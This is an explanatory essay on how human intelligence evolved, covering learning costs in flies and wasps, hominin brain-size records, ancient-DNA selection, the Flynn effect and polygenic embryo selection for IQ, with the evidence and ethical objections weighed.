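Insects allow longer experiments. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected flies for learning over 51 generations. They offered females two kinds of fruit jelly on which to lay eggs and added bitter quinine to one. A few hours later they offered both again without quinine, and bred the next generation from the eggs laid on the jelly that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered which jelly to avoid therefore left more offspring. After about 15 generations, the flies were clearly better at remembering this.

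Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that fruit fly larvae from lines selected for learning competed less successfully than larvae from lines without this selection. The larvae did not have to learn anything in this test, so merely having the improved ability put them at a disadvantage.

Other fly experiments also found a trade-off between learning and survival. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young, though the difference disappeared with age. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that flies became worse at learning as they evolved to cope with poor food.

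A similar experiment found that wasps bred to learn better were hardly worse off. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied a tiny species that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Females spent an hour with pupae on blue or yellow paper, and a day later the researchers tested whether they preferred that colour. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 a perfect one, the score rose from 23 to 34 in ten generations. The better learners had about as much fat and as many offspring as the others. Their death rate was 22 per cent higher, but with 160 wasps in each group the true rate could have been anywhere from 12 per cent lower to 69 per cent higher. When the researchers stopped selecting, the wasps' learning declined over the next 22 generations, which suggests a small disadvantage that the experiment had not detected.

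The drawbacks of better learning also depend on where an animal lives. *The quick are the dead* reports that wild pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association survived longer than quick ones. It also describes male worms bred for learning that survived less well but fathered more offspring. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that large brains require smaller guts, said in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the guppy result to other species. These experiments make it likely that better learning often has drawbacks, but none of them shows what disadvantages a slightly better human brain would have had for a forager.

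### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Anyone who wants to improve the human mind therefore has to explain why people have not already evolved the proposed enhancement. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can explain it, the change may have a hidden drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of explanation that would make a change more promising.

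Conditions have changed since human brains evolved. A brain that grew for slightly longer in infancy would have needed more food when food was scarce, and a longer, riskier childhood. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, and far fewer children die. Foragers also needed to notice predators at the edge of their vision, while office workers need to read for hours. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that more capacity for symbols might now be worthwhile even if it left less for smell or for detecting motion. In the example of two abilities that share 10 units of tissue, moving 3 units raises one ability by 0.59 and lowers the other by 0.82, which is a net loss if both count equally. If the ability that gains tissue comes to matter twice as much, its gain counts as 1.18 and outweighs the loss.

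Another possible answer is that people want things that do not increase the number of their descendants. Someone might value an excellent long-term memory even if it reduced their fertility. Bostrom and colleagues warn that such a person should still find out what the side effect is, because it could be serious. Mice genetically engineered to have better memories, nicknamed "Doogie" mice, were also more sensitive to pain, which a person might accept in exchange for a better memory if they knew about it.

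Natural selection may also have been unable to produce the change. It could hardly have put silicon chips in a brain to help with calculation, even if they would have been useful. It can also get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would improve them. An engineer can make the large change all at once. Sometimes selection has not had enough time. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. At 25 years per generation, that is 230,000 years, most of the time *Homo sapiens* has existed.

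Modafinil, which reduces the need for sleep, is one proposed improvement that does badly on this test. One could argue that people evolved to sleep so much because it saved energy, which matters less now. But sleep has other functions that scientists do not fully understand, so sleeping less could do unforeseen harm.

The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the challenge assumes evolution produces optimal designs, which it often doesn't. Bostrom and colleagues replied that this mistake would only make people too cautious, since they would suspect hidden drawbacks where there are none. That is reasonable if people apply the challenge honestly, but a greater danger is that evolutionary explanations are easy to invent. An enthusiast can nearly always think of a reason why selection failed to produce a beneficial change. The challenge is useful for deciding what to study,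 but only experiments can show that a change is safe.

### When the old costs no longer apply

Hills and Hertwig accept that a "supermind", enhanced in every domain, is possible, but consider it extremely unlikely. Their doubt is strongest for the case they mainly wrote about, a drug that adjusts attention or memory in a healthy adult. Such a drug adds no brain tissue and shifts a balance that natural selection has had a long time to set. That balance may not suit modern life, but large gains in every domain would be surprising.

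The doubt is weaker for brains that grow differently. Plentiful food makes the brain's energy needs much less of a burden, and where surgery is safe, caesarean birth can remove the limit the pelvis sets on head size. Even without surgery, the pelvis limits only the head's size at birth. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so a baby could in principle be born with an ordinary head and keep growing its brain for longer. Harmful mutations would remain unless parents could avoid them through embryo selection or gene editing. A much larger brain would also need longer connections, which take up space and delay signals, and no one knows how to make a human brain grow larger without disturbing its development.

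A non-biological mind would avoid most of these constraints. It would not have to be born, survive a long childhood or find food in a drought. It would need electricity, but its owners could supply far more than the roughly 15 watts a human brain uses. Extra resources also weaken trade-offs between abilities. If the two abilities that shared 10 units shared 20 instead, an equal split would raise both from 2.24 to 3.16. Remembering every detail might still conflict with noticing what matters, but a machine could use a separate system for each.

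Hills and Hertwig's attention example would still apply, because any mind with limited time has to decide when to leave one problem for another. A machine that worked a thousand times faster would also have to decide this well, but it would get through a thousand times as many problems.

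## How the human brain grew, and whether the growth fed itself

The drawbacks of a large brain help explain why it stopped growing, but they make it harder to understand why it grew so much. Over about three million years, the brains of human ancestors roughly tripled in size, although every increase meant finding more food. Many biologists suspect that the growth fed itself, because each gain in brainpower made the next one more valuable. Others think a difficult environment was enough to explain it.

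### The record in skulls

Brains rarely fossilise, so researchers estimate their size from the space inside the skull. According to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, a 2023 review, the earliest hominins (species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees) had brains of around 350 millilitres. *Homo sapiens* averaged 1,499 millilitres late in the last ice age, and most of the increase came in the second half of the time between the two. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives about 450 millilitres for *Australopithecus* some three million years ago, similar to the brain size of great apes.

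*Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) used the brain and body masses below for six later species. The last column shows each species' brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a placental mammal of the same body weight.

| Species | Earliest fossils (years ago, roughly) | Brain (kg) | Body (kg) | Brain relative to body |
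|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 million | 0.60 | 32.0 | 3.85 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9 million | 0.85 | 56.0 | 3.55 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million | 0.98 | 55.0 | 4.15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 | 1.16 | 54.2 | 4.97 |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 | 1.44 | 66.4 | 5.30 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 1.31 | 51.1 | 5.87 |

Some of the growth came with larger bodies. Between *H. habilis* and *H. ergaster*, an African form that many researchers class as *H. erectus*, the brain grew by 42 per cent and the body by 75 per cent. From *H. ergaster* to *H. heidelbergensis*, the brain grew by another 36 per cent while the body stayed about the same size.

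Some species kept small brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 millilitres, yet it made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, which lived in South Africa while Neanderthals lived elsewhere, had a brain of 465 to 610 millilitres.

### Steady growth or steps

If brains grew because members of a species competed with or learned from one another, the growth should show up within species. For example, if average brain size rose from 500 to 600 millilitres during one species' existence and from 600 to 700 during its successor's, all the growth would have happened within species. If it instead stayed at 500 throughout the first species and at 700 throughout the second, all the growth would have happened between them.

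Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls to separate brain growth within species from growth between one species and the next. They ran each analysis 1,000 times, varying the family tree and the age, species and body mass assigned to each skull. Within species, later skulls had larger brains. After accounting for this trend and for body mass, they found no further trend from earlier species to later ones, and lineages that had split more often did not have larger brains. Brain size increased faster within more recent species. They note that this would fit feedback between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language.

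*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. It argues that social or other within-species processes could not have driven the growth, because the record contains too many long periods without change, both within regions and across the Old World.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Püschel and colleagues fitted one trend to each species, and a species whose brains stayed the same size for half its existence and then grew would also show a rising trend. Their result therefore allows for pauses, but it counts against the idea that brains grew mainly when new species formed. The result depends on assigning skulls to the right species, though they got much the same answer with several classifications.

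The acceleration is weaker evidence for feedback. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that statistical models with accelerating growth fitted hominin brains better than models without it. But a changing climate or a better diet could also have sped up growth. Growth at a constant percentage rate also looks like acceleration when plotted in millilitres. At such a rate, a brain that grew from 450 to 1,350 millilitres in three million years would gain about 200 millilitres in the first million years, 290 in the second and 410 in the third.

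### Whether brains have shrunk since the ice age

Human brains have stopped growing, and they may have shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease over the last 10,000 years at about 10 per cent, or 100 to 150 millilitres. In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and his colleagues dated it to only about 3,000 years ago. They used 985 brain sizes, according to Discover's *Has there been a decrease in brain size among modern humans?* They proposed that people in complex societies could rely on knowledge stored by the group and needed less brain tissue of their own, according to UNLV's *No, human brain did not shrink 3000 years ago*. They compared this with changes in ant colonies.

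Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) objected that farming and complex societies arose at different times around the world. If these caused brains to shrink, the decrease should appear at different dates in different populations, but DeSilva's team had not organised the data to test this. Villmoare and Grabowski found no decrease over the last three millennia, and a Haaretz headline listed in UNLV's *Brian Villmoare In The News* gives their conclusion as no change in 300,000 years. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that numerous independent lines of evidence show a reduction since late in the ice age, and that the open questions are when and why it happened.

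Villmoare and Grabowski's criticism weakens the proposed date and cause of the reduction more than the claim that brains shrank. Smaller bodies might explain part of the shrinkage, although Püschel and colleagues found little connection between brain size and body mass within a species. Either way, brains had stopped growing before farming began.

### How growth could feed itself

Social competition is one way for brain growth to feed itself. In 2005 Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward argued that once human ancestors had gained enough control over their surroundings, the main pressure on them shifted from predators and hunger to competition with other people. Rivals become harder to outwit as their brains improve, whereas winters do not get colder as people get better at surviving them. Each gain therefore raises the level that the next generation needs to keep up.

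*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* raises the question of why animals would live in close groups if the main result was exploitation by their neighbours. Protection from predators is one possible answer, but the question suggests that competition is only part of the explanation. Cooperation can also start an arms race in intelligence. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated simple neural networks in situations where an individual gains by cheating a cooperative partner, but mutual cooperation is better than mutual cheating. Selection favoured networks that made better decisions, and once intelligent strategies were present, it favoured still more intelligence.

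Michael Muthukrishna and his colleagues emphasise cultural learning. A larger brain can hold more of what other people know, and useful knowledge brings in food that can support a larger brain. If people with larger brains also add to this shared knowledge, their children have more to learn, so a larger brain becomes more valuable. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that almost any skill could drive this process, including skill at manipulating rivals, as long as it is mentally demanding, requires accurate copying and helps people to reproduce.

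Ecological explanations start from the difficulty of finding and processing food. Better foragers get more energy, which can support more brain tissue. But without rivals who improve in response, brain growth should stop once further skill brings in too little extra food to fuel the added tissue.

### An explosion in a simulation

Gavrilets and Vose simulated social competition in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (2006). In a population of 50 to 150, males invented strategies, copied them from one another and used them to compete for mates. Some genes controlled how easily a male learned, and others controlled how many strategies his brain could hold. The population started with neither ability, and both reduced a male's chance of survival, to represent the drawbacks of a large brain. The model left out competition among females.

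Almost nothing happened for the first stretch, which typically lasted 5,000 to 25,000 generations. A male who could learn but had no room to store strategies was worse off than one with neither ability, as was a male who had room but could not learn. A larger brain helped only when a male had both abilities and someone to copy. After this slow start, both abilities rose quickly and reached high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or 125,000 to 250,000 years at 25 years per generation.

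The growth then levelled off. Learning ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, settled where greater mating success balanced lower survival, but capacity rose until it was close to the highest value the program allowed. In one set of runs, where that limit was 64 strategies, average capacity reached 57.0 when a male who won every contest could fertilise 20 females, and 47.5 when he could fertilise only five. The model therefore gives little indication of where capacity would stop in a real brain, because the limit was partly an assumption.

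In the model, the strategies also became simpler during the explosion. Complex strategies were more useful, but simple ones were easier to learn and spread faster, so larger brains held more strategies but not more complex ones. Gavrilets and Vose warned against applying the model directly to human history, and it does not explain why only one lineage had such an explosion. But it shows that an arms race could have raised mental abilities quickly enough.

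### When competition stops brains growing

González-Forero and Gardner asked which mix of problems would produce a brain and body of human size. They modelled females who divided their energy between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain learned and stored skills that brought in more energy. Estimates of how much energy brain tissue uses came from measurements of real people. Each female worked alone on some problems posed by nature and with a partner on others. She also competed against other females, either one-on-one or pair against pair.

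In the scenario that best matched *Homo sapiens*, individuals faced about 60 per cent of problems alone against nature and 30 per cent with a partner against nature. Another 10 per cent were contests between pairs, and almost none were contests between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because a female could rely on her partner's skills and put less into her own. McNally and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their networks had to deal with partners who might cheat.

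Competition between individuals sometimes produced larger brains, but in bodies smaller than a human's. When groups competed often and their members also cooperated, arms races could begin, but brain size then cycled up and down or collapsed instead of staying large. Getting food from large-brained rivals became so difficult that extra brain tissue used more energy than it helped obtain, and females did better by reproducing early.

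Human-sized brains also required young females to keep getting noticeably better at obtaining food as they learned more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture made this possible, since a child who can learn from a whole population is less likely to run out of useful things to learn. Their result favours ecological challenge as an explanation, but perhaps only when culture keeps learning worthwhile.

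The exact percentages deserve little weight, because González-Forero and Gardner found them by searching for the mix that best reproduced adult brain and body size, and nobody has measured how ancestral foragers divided their time. More impressively, the same mix also gave roughly the right ages for human childhood, adolescence and adulthood.

In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) used a later version of the model to follow brain size through evolutionary time. The paper concluded that brains expanded because the genes that enlarged them also increased the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and not because selection directly favored larger brains. Brains could still help in the model, but only by bringing in the energy to grow follicles, because the model keeps survival constant and makes fertility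 depend only on follicles.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, compared this version with fossils. The simulated line that led to *Homo sapiens* took about 2.8 million years by their rough conversion, which fits the record fairly well. But simulated Neanderthals reached their full brain size much too early, and the brain of simulated *H. habilis* fluctuated between 400 and almost 1,000 grams. Brain size in each line eventually settled near a stable value, so growth ended in this model too.

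### Better wiring and larger brains

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the same history to argue about intelligence more generally. He claimed that brains grew because extra brain tissue had become more useful for reproduction, probably because their wiring had improved.

Better wiring could lead to either a smaller or a larger brain. If a hunter can already outwit every deer, a more efficient brain could shrink and do the same work with less food. But efficiency can also increase consumption, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. When lamps use less energy, people may light so many more of them that they spend more on lighting than before. Because hominin brains grew, Yudkowsky inferred that more thinking still brought substantial benefits and that more tissue still brought substantially more thinking.

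Suppose a brain of size B brings a benefit of a√B, where a is the quality of its wiring, and a burden of B. The net benefit is largest when B = a²/4. If a is 2, the best size is 1 unit and the benefit is 2. Doubling the wiring quality to 4 raises the best size to 4 units and the benefit to 8. With the old wiring, a brain of 4 units would bring a benefit of only 4, so crediting the whole gain to size would overestimate the effect of size alone.

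Yudkowsky therefore did not treat brain size as a measure of intelligence. He thought most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and humans must lie in the wiring, because selection can change an organ's size quickly and would not have needed millions of years just to enlarge the brain. He also stressed that what humans gained over chimpanzees came with only about a fourfold increase in brain size.

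In the same calculation, the best size would also rise from 1 to 4 if the wiring stayed the same but each unit of brain tissue became half as much of a burden. Meat, cooking or help with childcare could have reduced that burden, so growth alone does not prove that the wiring improved.

Yudkowsky also argued from timing. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed, yet he saw steady or slightly accelerating growth. He accepted that selection may have focused more and more on brains, hiding some of the increasing difficulty. But he thought this effect was limited, because mutations with tiny benefits rarely spread. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a whole population and, if it does, takes about 875 generations among 500,000 individuals. With a benefit of 0.1 per cent, the chance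 falls to 0.2 per cent.

### Staying ahead of the neighbours

A mutation that adds little to general ability can still bring a large reproductive benefit if it helps its carriers beat their rivals. Suppose two rivals score 100 and 101 on some measure of problem-solving, and the higher scorer wins 60 per cent of their contests. If everyone's score later rises to about 200, a rival with 201 might still win 60 per cent of contests against one with 200. Selection for one more point would be as strong as before, even if that point didn't help anyone survive a drought. Steady brain growth would then show only that outperforming rivals brought a reproductive advantage.

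Yudkowsky acknowledged this problem in the case of mate choice, where people might all prefer whoever seems even slightly cleverer. But he thought explaining the whole record this way would require a contrived reading of the evidence, given how far people are ahead of chimpanzees. Gavrilets and Vose's model strengthens the objection, since brains in it grew while the strategies they held became simpler. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, however, competition between individuals played almost no part in the closest match, which weakens the objection.

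Language complicates the comparison with chimpanzees, because people reached the Moon partly by passing on knowledge, and a species can gain that ability only once. Yudkowsky answered that people may have only begun to develop it, since they still cannot copy a skill directly from one mind to another. He also considered that this early progress may have brought most of the benefit, in which case further improvements would matter much less.

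He thought that if progress had become steadily harder, other species should have been catching up. Some hominins arguably did. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of people today, but they died out about 40,000 years ago. People may have no close rivals in intelligence now because the nearest ones went extinct.

The end of brain growth also needs an explanation. Yudkowsky pointed out that many people with larger-than-average heads are born without killing their mothers, so birth does not seem to set a hard limit at the present size. He inferred that selection for larger brains has been weak in recent human evolution. Skull measurements cannot show why. More thinking may no longer have led to more descendants, which would leave room for cleverer minds. Another possibility is that extra tissue no longer added much thinking, which would suggest a limit on brains like ours.

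### Whether people were only just clever enough

The claim that humans have roughly the minimum intelligence for civilisation assumes that civilisation began soon after it became possible, before people could evolve far above that minimum. But if brains reached their present size 300,000 years ago, about 290,000 years passed before anyone farmed. That is more than 11,000 generations, which is longer than the entire explosion took in Gavrilets and Vose's simulation of brain evolution.

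The delay was short on an evolutionary scale, at only about 4 per cent of the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees. Brains grew by an average of about 300 millilitres per million years over the last three million, and at that rate 290,000 years would have added less than 90 millilitres. If wiring improved at a similarly slow pace, people would not have risen far above the minimum in that time.

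People may have been capable of farming long before they tried it. The last ice age was cold, dry and unstable, and small populations accumulate knowledge slowly. After the ice age ended, farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, among peoples whose ancestors had lived apart for much longer. A shared change in climate explains this better than the same mutation arising in every population, so the ability to farm was probably tens of thousands of years old by then.

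But climate can't explain the whole delay, because farming didn't begin during an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago. People then may have lacked the knowledge or the population to farm. Their brains may also have differed in ways that total size doesn't measure, since the early skulls from Jebel Irhoud are longer and lower than those of people today.

The minimum intelligence needed is also unclear. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food with brains smaller than a pinhead, so farming itself takes little intelligence. Writing and metalwork surely take more, but a species somewhat less clever than humans might develop them if its members copied one another accurately and had more time.

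The threshold argument is stronger when applied to people since civilisation began. Too few generations have passed since the invention of writing for people to have evolved far beyond its inventors. The inventors were intelligent enough to create it, but because writing took so long to appear, the minimum intelligence needed could be considerably lower.

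## Whether human intelligence is still changing

If people have evolved little since the invention of writing, natural selection for intelligence may have ended. Miles uses this idea to argue that no evolved species can become smarter than humans. His argument assumes that culture ends selection for intelligence, and that every species that develops culture stops at about the same level of intelligence. It also assumes that the need for stable groups keeps intelligence low among animals. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, and small groups give cheats fewer opportunities, so chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred.

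Miles calls the levels of intelligence before and after language "hard ceilings", but the lower one would be only the level that selection favored, and the upper one only the level at which selection supposedly stopped. It is also unclear why every species should stop at the same level. A solitary, octopus-like species might need far more intelligence than a primate before it could cooperate in large groups, and its culture would begin at a level of intelligence above ours.

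The weakest premise is that culture ends selection, because culture can make some genetic variants more useful. Where people kept cattle, for example, adults who could digest milk got more food from their herds, and the variant that lets adults digest milk became common in Europe. Culture could still have removed the advantage of intelligence in particular, since someone who copies a plough benefits from it as much as its inventor does. Researchers can now use ancient DNA to test this for one part of the world.

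### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Geneticists can't test the intelligence of people who died long ago, but they can use DNA from skeletons to calculate a polygenic score, which is used to predict a trait from many small genetic effects. They first compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of living people with those people's test results. Each genetic variant gets a small weight based on how much better or worse its carriers do on the tests, and a person's score is the sum of the weights for all the variants they carry.

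*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) calculated such scores for 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East during the past 18,000 years, and for 6,438 living people. Over the last 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, give or take 0.12. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and for IQ it is 15 points.) The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. These labels describe what the variants predict today, since nobody had a salary or a school certificate for most of that time.

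If one standard deviation of the score goes with about 4 IQ points, as is roughly true of such scores today, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations would be worth about 3 IQ points under modern conditions. This is well below 11 points (0.74 × 15) because the score captures only a small part of what makes people differ. Variants that the score misses may also have become more or less common, so the true change could be larger or smaller. A gain of a few points would still leave people today close in intelligence to the inventors of writing.

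Migration could produce a false result. Farmers from Anatolia and later herders from the steppe replaced much of Europe's population, and any variant the newcomers happened to carry became more common. Akbari and colleagues therefore tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict their variants beyond what their genetic relationship to everyone else in the sample already predicted. The score for height had appeared to change far more than chance could explain, but the change disappeared after this correction.

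The team also checked the result for schooling with weights from East Asian studies, which should not contain the same errors from European migration, and the trend remained. Weights from comparisons within families gave weaker support. All three of the team's tests passed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, but only narrowly, because family studies are still small.

It is unclear which trait natural selection favoured. Akbari and colleagues found no change in the genetic score for brain volume, although the variants for larger brains and longer schooling overlap. The variants that predict better test results also overlap heavily with those that protect against traits linked to type 2 diabetes. Selection might have favoured bodies that coped with a farmer's diet, and any effect on thinking might have been a by-product.

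The timing still counts against Miles. The score rose mainly before about 2,000 years ago, and Dwarkesh Patel's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, an interview with the geneticist David Reich, puts most of the increase between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago. By then many people in the region lived in cities and states, where Miles expects selection to have stopped. The trend did level off afterwards, which is consistent with a weaker version of his claim.

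The results also don't suggest a steady climb that will one day resume. If selection had pushed variants in one direction this strongly for tens of thousands of years, Europeans and East Asians would have completely different variants at many places in their DNA, but there are hardly any such places. According to Akbari and colleagues, the simplest explanation is that selection on each variant has changed over time.

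### Family background and comparisons between populations

Polygenic scores mix the effects of a person's own genes with the effects of their family. A child with many variants linked to longer schooling usually has parents who also carry many, and those parents may read more to the child or live near a better school. In 2018 an Icelandic team led by Augustine Kong tested this with the variants that parents had not passed on. These could affect a child only through the parents or the wider family, yet their effect on the child's education was about 30 per cent as large as that of the variants the child had inherited.

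Comparisons between siblings avoid most of this problem, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. In 2022 Aysu Okbay and her colleagues measured how much the effects of genetic scores shrank after they accounted for the parents' genes. The effect of the schooling score on education fell to about 56 per cent of its size in the general population, while the effect of a cognitive performance score on test results fell less, to about 82 per cent.

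Comparing populations raises further problems. Suppose four variants affect a trait, and each copy adds one point. In one population their frequencies are 80, 80, 20 and 20 per cent, and in another they are 20, 20, 80 and 80. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the average in both populations is 4 points. But if geneticists have discovered only the first two variants, they will calculate averages of 3.2 and 0.8, a gap of 2.4 points that doesn't exist.

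*Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin et al., 2026) shows with simulations that populations can differ in the frequencies of many variants without any matching difference in the trait's average. Genetic scores from real data also predict less accurately the more distantly people are related to those in the original study, and environmental differences can bias their weights. Statistical adjustments don't reliably help. For example, a standard adjustment for ancestry removes all differences between groups in a score for skin colour, although those differences are real and largely genetic.

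Biologists can settle such questions in plants by growing both strains in the same field, but nobody could ethically do the equivalent with people. Gaps between populations in average polygenic scores are therefore not evidence that the populations differ genetically in intelligence, and the West Eurasian results cannot be used to compare living peoples.

### Selection against schooling scores

In twentieth-century Iceland, by contrast, selection acted against genetic variants associated with more education. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) compared polygenic scores for education with the number of children of 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average and had their first child seven months later. For men, the difference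 was 0.054 children.

The shortfall came from higher-scoring women having fewer children at 21 or younger. They also had fewer children in their twenties, but made up for that after 30. Time at university can't fully explain this, because the pattern was almost as strong among women who had only compulsory schooling.

As a result, the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, the decline would reverse West Eurasia's ten-thousand-year rise in the schooling score in about 630 years, though the two teams built their scores differently.

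Converting this into IQ takes more guesswork. In a sample of 1,577 Icelanders, a difference of one standard deviation in the score was associated with a difference of 3.8 IQ points, so the measured fall would equal 0.038 points per decade. But the score explained only 3.74 per cent of the variation in education, and Kong and colleagues assumed that all the relevant genes together would explain 30 per cent. If the undiscovered variants behave like the known ones, the fall is about eight times as large (30 ÷ 3.74), or 0.30 points per decade. This figure is probably too high, since the 3.8 points include effects of family background.

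Results from elsewhere are less uniform. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* found that selection on education acted in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar results from Norway, Finland and the United States. Most of those studies measured education itself, which can affect family size even where genes play no part. The same paper reports that data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, show a genetic link between more education and fewer children. Kong and colleagues expect such selection to depend on social conditions and accept that it could be temporary. For example, cheap contraception and later parenthood for everyone might remove much of the difference in early births.

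### The rise and stall of test scores

Test scores have changed much faster than any of this. Kong and colleagues cite an analysis in which average IQ rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade. That is ten times as fast as the largest genetic decline they calculated for Iceland. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn.

Natural selection could not have caused a rise of 3 IQ points per decade, or 9 points in a generation of 30 years. If children inherit half of their parents' advantage, each generation of parents would have to average 18 points more than the population they came from. That would require roughly the top quarter of scorers to have all the children, which did not happen.

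Flynn thought people had learned to think more abstractly. Asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. A modern schoolchild says that both are mammals, which is the answer that earns credit on an intelligence test. On this view, the average person learned habits of thought that make a human brain more useful, but did not gain a better brain. Better nutrition and longer schooling probably helped too.

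In several rich countries the rise has since stalled or reversed. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg reported in 2018 on more than 700,000 Norwegian men who had taken tests for military service. Scores rose among men born up to the mid-1970s and fell among those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between older and younger brothers. Brothers share the same parents, so less intelligent parents having more children could not explain the trend among them, and its causes must lie mainly in the environment.

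The stall is therefore not evidence that brains have reached a limit. Changes in schooling or reading habits could lower scores, and so could an outdated test. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and her colleagues found that scores fell between 2006 and 2018 on some kinds of puzzle but rose on one that involves rotating shapes in the mind. A general decline in brainpower would not easily explain this mixed result.

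### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can now choose between embryos by polygenic score, which replaces natural selection with a deliberate kind. The expected gain in IQ over an average embryo of the same couple is

gain = M(n) × s

where M(n) is the expected largest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos.

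For five embryos, M(n) is 1.16. The value of s depends on how well the score predicts IQ. In a 2018 study by James Lee and colleagues, the best scores explained up to 10 per cent of the variation in cognitive test performance. That is a correlation of √0.10, or about 0.32, so one standard deviation of the score corresponds to √0.10 × 15, or 4.7, IQ points. Multiplying by 0.82, the within-family figure from Okbay's team, reduces this to 3.9. Siblings' scores have about half the variance of strangers' scores, so their standard deviation is 0.71 times as large, and s is about 2.75 points. The expected gain from choosing the best of five embryos is then 1.16 × 2.75, or 3.2 points.

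In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom gave much higher figures. They assumed that s was 7.5 points, roughly its value if geneticists knew the effect of every variant that raises or lowers IQ.

| Embryos | M(n) | Gain if s = 2.75 | Gain if s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.9 | 18.8 |

Ehud Karavani and his colleagues used the scores available in 2019 and estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points. The two papers agree on the method, but Shulman and Bostrom calculated what selection could achieve with nearly complete knowledge, while Karavani's team calculated what it could achieve at the time. Better scores would close the gap, but more embryos help surprisingly little. Going from 10 to 100 embryos adds less than going from 1 to 5, and few women produce close to 100 eggs.

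Even the average gain is hard to notice in a single child. Siblings commonly differ by 10 points or more for reasons no genetic score predicts, so a child chosen as the best of five embryos would outscore an unselected sibling only about six times in ten. In 28 large families with grown children that Karavani's team studied, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven. The best embryo may also fail to produce a baby, and the expected gain from the second best of five is only about 1.4 points.

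Some companies promise larger gains. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Heliospect Genomics, an American firm, was advertising an average gain of over six IQ points from choosing among ten embryos, which would require s to be at least 3.9. Newer scores may achieve that, but buyers can't know without independent tests within families. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, prompted by the start-up Nucleus launching an IQ prediction, argues that such predictions are inaccurate and confounded. Family studies do support an average effect, so "snake oil" is too strong a term for that, but it is fair for any claim to predict how clever a particular child will be.

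Several objections concern harm to the child. Variants can affect more than one trait, and in 2021 Patrick Turley and his colleagues warned that selecting embryos for education could raise the risk of bipolar disorder. Parents could also consider disease risks when they choose, but each extra goal reduces the gain in the others. The European Society of Human Genetics has called the practice unproven and unethical. Its defenders reply that all the embryos come from the same two parents, and that any of them might have been born without the test. That is a good answer to the fear of creating something unnatural, but it doesn't address the risks of IVF for parents who go through it only to get the test.

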